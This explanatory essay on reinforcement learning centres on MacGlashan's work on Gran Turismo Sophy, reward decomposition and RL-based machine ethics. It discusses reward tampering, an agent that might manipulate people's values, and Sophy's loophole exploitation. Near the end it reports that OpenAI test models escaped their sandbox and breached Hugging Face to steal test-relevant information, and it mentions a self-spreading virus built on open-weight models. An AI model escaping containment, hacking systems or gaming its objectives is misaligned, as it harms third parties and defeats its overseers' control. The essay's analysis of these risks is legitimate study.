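The team also had to design the penalty for leaving the track carefully, because cutting a corner can gain a lot of ground. Sophy earned no progress reward while off course, and the penalty grew with the square of its speed, so the penalty per second was four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h. At Sarthe, where speeds are much higher, the team made the penalty proportional to speed instead, but doubled it at two chicanes where cutting was especially advantageous. Without the off-course penalty, Sophy was slower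 at Maggiore and more likely to leave the track.

The agents' behaviour depended on their training opponents as well as the reward function. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced stronger opponents. Those that trained against aggressive cars became timid, apparently because they had learned that being near any other car leads to a crash. The team got the best results from a mixture of opponents that it chose by hand.

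People also chose which agent to race. The team saved thousands of policies during the project, and a committee compared the best on speed, skill and collisions before test drivers gave their opinions. At Sarthe in October, Sophy used one policy for the crowded start and a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Sophy's fair driving therefore came partly from human selection, so the result is weaker evidence that a reward function alone can capture an unwritten rule.

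MacGlashan was one of six people who "led the research and development efforts", according to the paper's note on contributions, and Peter Wurman managed the project. The note doesn't specify what each of the six did. The sportsmanship article suggests that MacGlashan worked closely on the collision penalties and on how Sophy perceives opponents. He also co-wrote Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), about preparing for elite competition. QR-SAC, the practice scenarios and the race results were the work of the whole team.

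### Splitting the value function

When an agent with eight reward components drives timidly, its Q-values show that hanging back scores highest, but not which component is responsible. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method that learns a separate Q-function for each component. MacGlashan is the first author, so this is the Sony work most clearly his own.

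The method relies on a simple fact about averages. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, then the total future reward is the same weighted sum of each component's future reward. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and discounting multiplies every component at a given step by the same number. Therefore:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

This holds only if every Q evaluates the policy the agent actually follows. Each component can be as complicated as the designer likes.

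For example, suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one for two more steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 and all weights equal to 1. An overtaking car makes 10 metres of progress per step, worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Passing on the inside has a 20 per cent chance of a collision on the second step, with a penalty of 30, which contributes 0.9 × 0.2 × (−30) = −5.4. Passing on the outside has a 50 per cent chance of running off the track, with a penalty of 20, which contributes −9. Following safely makes 7 metres of progress per step.

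| Action | Progress | Collision | Off-track | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Pass inside | 19 | −5.4 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Pass outside | 19 | 0 | −9 | 10 |

Adding the rewards together first gives the same answer. The inside pass earns 10 on the first step and an average of 10 − 6 = 4 on the second, which gives 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6.

Now suppose the trained agent always follows. Its critic's value for the inside pass is 10, which breaks down into 19 for progress and −9 for collisions. The −9 implies a one-in-three chance of a crash. If test drives show that only one inside pass in five ends in a crash, the critic is wrong, and the designer should look at what the agent can observe or which opponents it practised against. If one in three does end in a crash, the prediction is right and the agent needs to drive better. Without the breakdown, a designer might cut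 the collision penalty in both cases.

MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each component's influence, meaning how much the agent's choice would change without it. In the table, removing the off-track component would make the outside pass the best option, so that component influences the choice. Removing the collision component would leave the inside pass as the best option, so it has no influence here despite its penalty. For continuous controls such as steering, influence is how steeply a component's Q changes with the action. A large component therefore has little influence if it is about the same whatever the agent does.

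SAC-D applies the idea to soft actor-critic (SAC). The critic network has one output per reward component, each output learns from its own reward, and the actor uses the weighted sum of the outputs. SAC's bonus for varied actions becomes one more component.

This simple version performed significantly worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values, and the team traced part of the problem to doing this separately for each component. Suppose one critic gives two components values of 10 and −2, and the other gives 7 and 0. Their totals are 8 and 7, but taking the lower value for each component gives 7 − 2 = 5, which is lower than either total. SAC-D therefore takes all its values from whichever critic has the lower total. The team also added CAGrad, a method that stops a component with very large errors from dominating the learning.

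On eight standard simulated tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC overall, and much better at walking over obstacles on two legs. But CAGrad cut SAC-D's training speed on that task from 142 steps per second to 26, while plain SAC ran at 174. That slowdown is a serious drawback for an agent that already takes ten days to train.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the tools to find several faults. In a moon-landing game, the agent predicted its rewards accurately except for the landing bonus, which it missed after touchdown. The game delayed the bonus, and nothing the agent observed changed during the delay. Adding a timer to its observations raised the correlation between predicted and actual landing rewards from 0.52 to 0.996.

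In the obstacle task, agents tended to stand still early in training because the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. Collision penalties had once made Sophy too cautious in a similar way. The agents started moving sooner when the falling penalty began at a hundredth of its usual weight and increased gradually.

These cases show that the tools can locate real faults, but not that they save designers time, because nobody compared designers working with and without them. SAC-D would eventually have learned good policies in both environments anyway. The experiments also didn't include Gran Turismo. A designer tuning rewards can recalculate the total for new weights, but the component values describe the old policy and may change once the agent retrains.

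### Letting a language model write the reward

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to automate reward design, which had taken MacGlashan's team a long time. MacGlashan was not an author, but Craig Sherstan, his collaborator on value decomposition, was. The system started from one instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

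In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions as code. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, to pick a winner. A researcher described the winner's faults, and GPT-4o revised the code. After four rounds, the team trained a final agent at full length and started it last in a field of 20. An agent failed if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

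| Method | Runs that met the conduct limits | Runs that beat Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system without human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments accounted for most of the change in the agents' conduct. GPT-4.1 was a good judge of which agent drove better, agreeing with people 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent agreement between people. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 judgements to be reliable and each run produced at most 40.

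This is a strong result for models that are now well out of date, but the test was easier than the one Sophy faced in 2021. It used one car, one track and the game's built-in opponents. Contact time also doesn't measure blame, and judging blame was the hardest part of the original problem. Ma and colleagues list Sophy's current reward, which still combines a penalty for any collision with a "complex penalty" meant to account for fault.

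### Sophy in the game, and agents that take instructions

Sophy reached the public in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 as a limited release on four circuits. It became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and later expanded to more than 500 cars, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. The goal had changed from winning to giving players a good race. Wurman told Digital Trends that the team had made Sophy stay within the track's lines more often, because putting two wheels on the grass was legal but poor style.

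MacGlashan's Sony AI profile lists no papers after 2022, but *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen et al., July 2026) includes him among its 41 authors and gives his affiliation as Sony Corporate Technology Center America. He worked on an agent for Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the player fights robotic animals. The paper describes Wurman's contribution as work done "while at Sony", so Wurman has apparently left the company.

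A coachable agent has a fixed reward for its main task and adjustable rewards for different styles. During training, the system varies the style weights and gives them to the agent as input, so it learns how to behave under each setting. The user can then change the weights while the agent is playing. Value decomposition is more limited, because changing the weights only re-scores the existing policy without changing how it behaves.

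In Gran Turismo, a user can make Sophy save fuel or tyres, delaying a pit stop by as much as 60 per cent but adding two to three seconds per lap. Another setting controls how aggressive it appears. In Horizon, the team tested 20 styles in 57,000 battles, and the agent switched weapons on request in under a second. Following a style closely can reduce the agent's win rate, which fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 at the strongest setting for hand-to-hand combat.

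In Sony AI's 2025 article about its RL researchers, the team named exploration, generalisation and unstable training as RL's main unsolved problems. Exploration and instability both affected Sophy's training. The team had to build rare racing situations by hand because Sophy would seldom have encountered them on its own. Sophy also kept gaining and losing small skills after its overall performance had levelled off, so a committee had to choose among saved policies. The Horizon agent generalises better in some ways than others. It won at least 88 per cent of its fights against three machines it had never encountered, including a flying one, but its win rate fell from 75 per cent to 23 against two Thunderjaws at once.

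## Arguments about ethical machines, learning and AI risk

Sophy's developers could recognise bad driving, and they adjusted the rewards until most of it stopped. At Brown, MacGlashan had considered a harder case, in which a machine must act before it knows what people value. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* that RL is the right framework for studying such a machine.

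Much of the earlier work relied on rules. One system let a robot refuse a command if it could prove that obeying would violate a principle in its knowledge base. Another, MedEthEx, learned from medical cases which duty should take priority when duties conflict, but people had to supply the list of duties. Abel and colleagues objected that such systems can't handle a situation their rules don't cover, or act sensibly when it is uncertain which rule is right.

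### A goal hidden in the state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the ordinary MDP's assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. For example, an agent driving a taxi whose passenger hasn't yet named a destination can only hold a belief, such as a 50 per cent chance of A and a 50 per cent chance of D, and revise it when the passenger points east. A POMDP therefore adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the hidden state and the agent's last action. Under the best policy, the agent takes the whole history of observations into account. It sometimes chooses an action that earns no reward, such as asking a question, because the answer leads to better choices later.

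In the 2016 design, the hidden state includes the "true" ethical utility function, which scores outcomes the way people would want the agent to score them. The agent cannot observe this function and has to infer it from what people say and do. SABL, inverse reinforcement learning and MacGlashan's work on English commands could all supply the evidence.

Stuart Armstrong had proposed a different design in 2015, in which the agent maximises an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. Learning changes the weights and therefore the agent's goal, so an agent that judges the future by its present goal may prefer not to learn.

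Armstrong's example, Cake or Death, shows the difference. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is right, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right. The wrong choice is worth 0. It can also ask a companion, who always answers correctly.

- Baking at once is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Killing at once is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
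- Asking first and then doing the right thing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The POMDP agent therefore asks. An agent that judges everything by its present 50–50 average always values a cake at 0.5 and the killings at 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, for an average of 1, so this agent kills without asking. The POMDP removes the problem because the objective stays fixed and only the agent's beliefs about it change, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

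The calculation for asking ignores discounting. With a discount factor γ, the reward after asking comes one step later and is worth 2γ, so asking beats killing only if γ is above 0.75. The calculation also assumes that the companion is reliable. If the companion is right only 70 per cent of the time and answers "cake", killing is still worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 for baking. The agent would kill people whichever answer it heard, because none of its candidate values penalises wrongful killing. The POMDP makes the agent willing to learn, but it can't correct that omission.

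### The Burning Room

Abel and colleagues also devised their own dilemma. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the robot has a 70 per cent chance of being destroyed on the short route. The long route avoids the flames, but the delay gives the object a 5 per cent chance of burning. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the robot or the object, which might be a pet or a can of soda.

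A quick delivery scores 10 and a slow one 6. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person values it more than the object and 5 otherwise. Asking subtracts 0.5. The table uses the values printed in the paper, without discounting. The even-odds column averages the two columns before it.

| Policy | Fire, robot matters more | Fire, object matters more | Fire, even odds | No fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
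| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 | 10 |
| Ask first if there is a fire | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 10 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask, and that otherwise it should take the short route. But by their own numbers, asking is the best choice in a fire only if the robot is already more than 62.5 per cent sure that the object matters more. At even odds, the long route is slightly better.

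The printed values also contain errors. The long route's 5.7 leaves out the 10-point penalty for a burnt object. Including it lowers that route's value to 5.2 and the value of asking to 5.35, which makes asking slightly better. More seriously, the −11 is based on the robot delivering the object only if it survives, while the 6.5 is based on the robot always delivering it. If delivery always requires survival, the 6.5 becomes −0.5. The long route is then better whatever the person prefers, and the robot has no reason to ask. These errors don't undermine the general argument for POMDPs, but the experiment is a weak demonstration of it.

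The paper also argues that an agent of this kind avoids inquiries that could themselves be very harmful, so it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to learn whether such experiments are wrong. That is true if the agent already gives real weight to the possibility that they are very wrong, and Cake or Death shows what happens when it doesn't.

Abel and colleagues acknowledged that computation is a more basic difficulty. No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP that runs indefinitely, and the problem is intractable even when the POMDP has a fixed time limit. They hoped for approximations with a guaranteed limit on the error. They also left open who should teach the agent, what it should do when teachers disagree or other people behave badly, and how it could explain itself.

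Few researchers used the same method. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work published before 2024, lists only two papers that use POMDPs, compared with 13 that train agents on several objectives at once. The most common approach was to change the reward function. Teams rarely shared test problems, and they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, so there is little evidence about which approach works best.

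### Would the agent tamper with its reward?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning is a poor basis for an ethical machine. He thought a clever enough agent would seize control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum. Abel and colleagues replied that this applies only to an agent that doesn't know its reward function and tries to maximise the rewards it observes.

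Suppose a taxi gets its reward from a light that comes on when a passenger reaches D. If the taxi's goal is to have the light on, it could rewire the light. If its goal is instead to have the passenger at D, it will predict that rewiring the light leaves the passenger where he was, and assign that plan a value of zero.

The distinction is sound, and later work on reward tampering kept it. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2019) agreed that an agent has no reason to alter its reward function if it judges plans by its current one, but pointed out that it may still tamper with the function's inputs. A taxi that scores camera images could hold a picture of D in front of the lens. The 2016 design is less vulnerable to this because it scores the hidden state, not the image.

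Another weakness is that asking never changes which answer is true in Cake or Death, whereas real people's values can change, and an agent can influence them. If the true utility function is whatever people currently want, an agent that could persuade them to want killing would raise its best score from 1 to 3. It would do so without tampering with any signal, and its reward function would be fully known.

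The reply also covers fewer systems than it seems to. Most deep RL agents, including Sophy, learn from reward numbers that arrive step by step, and nothing guarantees that the trained network has adopted the function that produced them. Even a known reward function can be wrong. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* describes every RL problem as a slightly incorrect model of reality, which makes strict guarantees hard to give. Peter Stone similarly said in Sony AI's 2025 article that it can be difficult to write a reward function that produces the behaviour a person wants. Sophy's early agents exploited loopholes in the collision rules without altering the reward.

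Another objection, from Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, is that an agent trained on human feedback can't justify a moral choice beyond saying that "it maximized the reward". They distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for a fitting reason. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has done a good thing but hasn't "got things right", a test that Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosophers McHugh and Way.

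A POMDP agent could explain its decisions somewhat better by reporting its beliefs about what people value and the results it expected from each action, as Abel and colleagues suggested. MacGlashan's later value decomposition can show which component of a reward drove a decision. Neither approach explains why that component should matter morally.

### *Decisions & Dragons* and the meaning of RL

MacGlashan now makes most of his public arguments in short posts and on his own website. He states on his Bluesky profile that his views and posts are his own, so they don't represent Sony's position.

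The website, *Decisions & Dragons*, answers questions about RL. It opened on 10 November 2024 with eight answers, on topics such as the difference between V and Q and why Q-learning struggles with continuous actions. In May 2025, MacGlashan added an answer on why subtracting a baseline helps in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and wrote code for a toy problem to show how the baseline reduces error. In *Decisions & Dragons Website Repo*, he explains that he runs the site alone, chooses questions that he thinks will give broader insight, and keeps a page of corrections from readers.

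On 15 August 2025, MacGlashan answered the question "Should we abandon RL?" with "obviously no", because "RL is a problem, not an approach." The problem is how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its own actions. On this view, a critic who has a better method than Q-learning or SAC has found a new way to do RL. He had made the same point in December 2024, when he told another user that methods the user had treated as separate from RL "fit comfortably in it".

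The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who argues that RL is unsuitable for reaching artificial general intelligence. Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning* recounts his cake analogy, which puts far more weight on learning from unlabelled data than on learning from rewards. Much of the dispute is about what "RL" means. LeCun objects to relying on trial and error, while MacGlashan defends RL as the problem that trial and error is meant to solve. MacGlashan's definition matches how RL researchers introduce their subject, but it makes RL almost impossible to abandon, and it doesn't settle how much of a system's training should consist of trial and error.

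### Can AI come from fitting datasets?

On 1 December 2024, MacGlashan urged researchers to "stop trying to solve the AI problem solely by fitting curated datasets". He accepted that the alternative was harder and that AI would therefore not arrive "soon". Sony AI's 2025 article gives two of his reasons: language models don't solve the problem of how agents learn by acting in real environments, and copying limits what a system can become. Sophy's team wanted to beat the best drivers rather than model average ones, a goal for which dataset fitting was "off the table".

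Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, holds a similar view and has started a company to build a system that never stops learning. One recent result on a single benchmark gives their view some support. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal.

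The strongest reply is that imitating people saves a huge amount of computation, because an agent that starts from nothing has to rediscover what evolution and culture have already worked out. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* makes this argument while accepting that babies and animals don't learn by predicting text. In a related argument, summarised in TNW's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy says that language models are less like animals than like ghosts distilled from human writing, and that improving them is a legitimate path.

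Developers have since combined the two. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes how they first train language models to imitate carefully chosen text and then use RL in specially built environments. The results have gone well beyond imitation. In 2026 a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and a computer checked every step, according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research.

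This evidence does not contradict MacGlashan's claim, because he wrote "solely" and these systems also learn by RL. His forecast has held up less well. He expected delays because progress would require something harder than dataset fitting, but imitation turned out to be a very good starting point for RL, and combining the two led to rapid progress.

### Waking up and going rogue

In his October 2021 interview with Sony AI, MacGlashan said that AI "is not magic and will not unexpectedly 'wake up' one day." He thought talk of magic confused people, even when researchers were only expressing excitement about progress on an old puzzle. He expanded on this on 11 December 2024, writing that people describe AI as an independent being that might come to life, when it is deliberately engineered: "we know what we built and we chose to build it."

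Engineers choose the training method, the data and the reward, but not each behaviour that results. MacGlashan made this point in 2021, when he marvelled that machines can learn to do things "in ways that we didn't anticipate". Most arguments about AI risk depend only on this possibility. Bostrom's agent seizes its reward signal without first becoming conscious, by finding a way to score highly that its designers failed to rule out.

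In 2026 MacGlashan called predictions of a rogue, all-powerful AI unscientific. The complaint goes back to the 2016 paper, in which Abel and colleagues wrote that most discussion of a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, used language vague enough to hide its assumptions. They proposed restating the idea in RL terms so that anyone could see what it required.

Other researchers share his doubts. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions. In an older blog post, *Superintelligence*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio found no scientific basis for precise forecasts of AI's progress. Despite those doubts, he has since become one of the most prominent scientists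 warning about loss of control.

In March 2026, Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* took the opposite view to MacGlashan's. OpenAI later disclosed that in July, models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test.

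The incident undercuts the idea that science can't study rogue AI behaviour. Risk researchers had long predicted that capable agents would break rules to get a better score, and that prediction could have proved false. How far such behaviour will scale is much less certain, and "unscientific" more fairly describes confident answers to that question in either direction. The incident doesn't show that an all-powerful AI is coming, nor does it suggest that the models had become conscious.

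### Cyberattack and open weights

MacGlashan is sceptical of some AI dangers, but in 2026 he urged caution about the skill of language-model agents at cyberattack. These positions are compatible because an agent can do great damage on a network without being all-powerful or having a will of its own.

Outsiders still had little information for judging the Hugging Face attack. A week after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). Neither company had given the exact date of the attack. If people choose what to build, as MacGlashan insists, then OpenAI is responsible for what its models did during testing and for explaining it.

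He also criticised Anthropic's position on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify them. The dispute began after Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, then signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement on 27 July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

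Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The industry letter, which Willison (2026) quotes, defends distillation as a widely used technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

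One argument against Anthropic is that a few companies and governments shouldn't control who can use the best models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that recent displays of such control by Anthropic and the US government are pushing businesses and other countries to look for alternatives. The July attack is a good example for this side, since Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model running on its own machines.

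Amodei replies that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and that developers can do little to monitor or restrict their use. A prototype computer virus supports his concern. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built it to run on open-weight models, using the computing power of the machines it infects, as Clark reports in *Import AI 467*. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off an attacker's account, but this virus doesn't need one. Amodei also worries that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

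Amodei isn't seeking a ban, but mandatory testing could have a similar effect on the most capable open models. A strict regulator would have to fail any model that can pass only with safeguards that users can remove after downloading it. He says tests should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, which leaves the hardest decision to whoever designs the tests.
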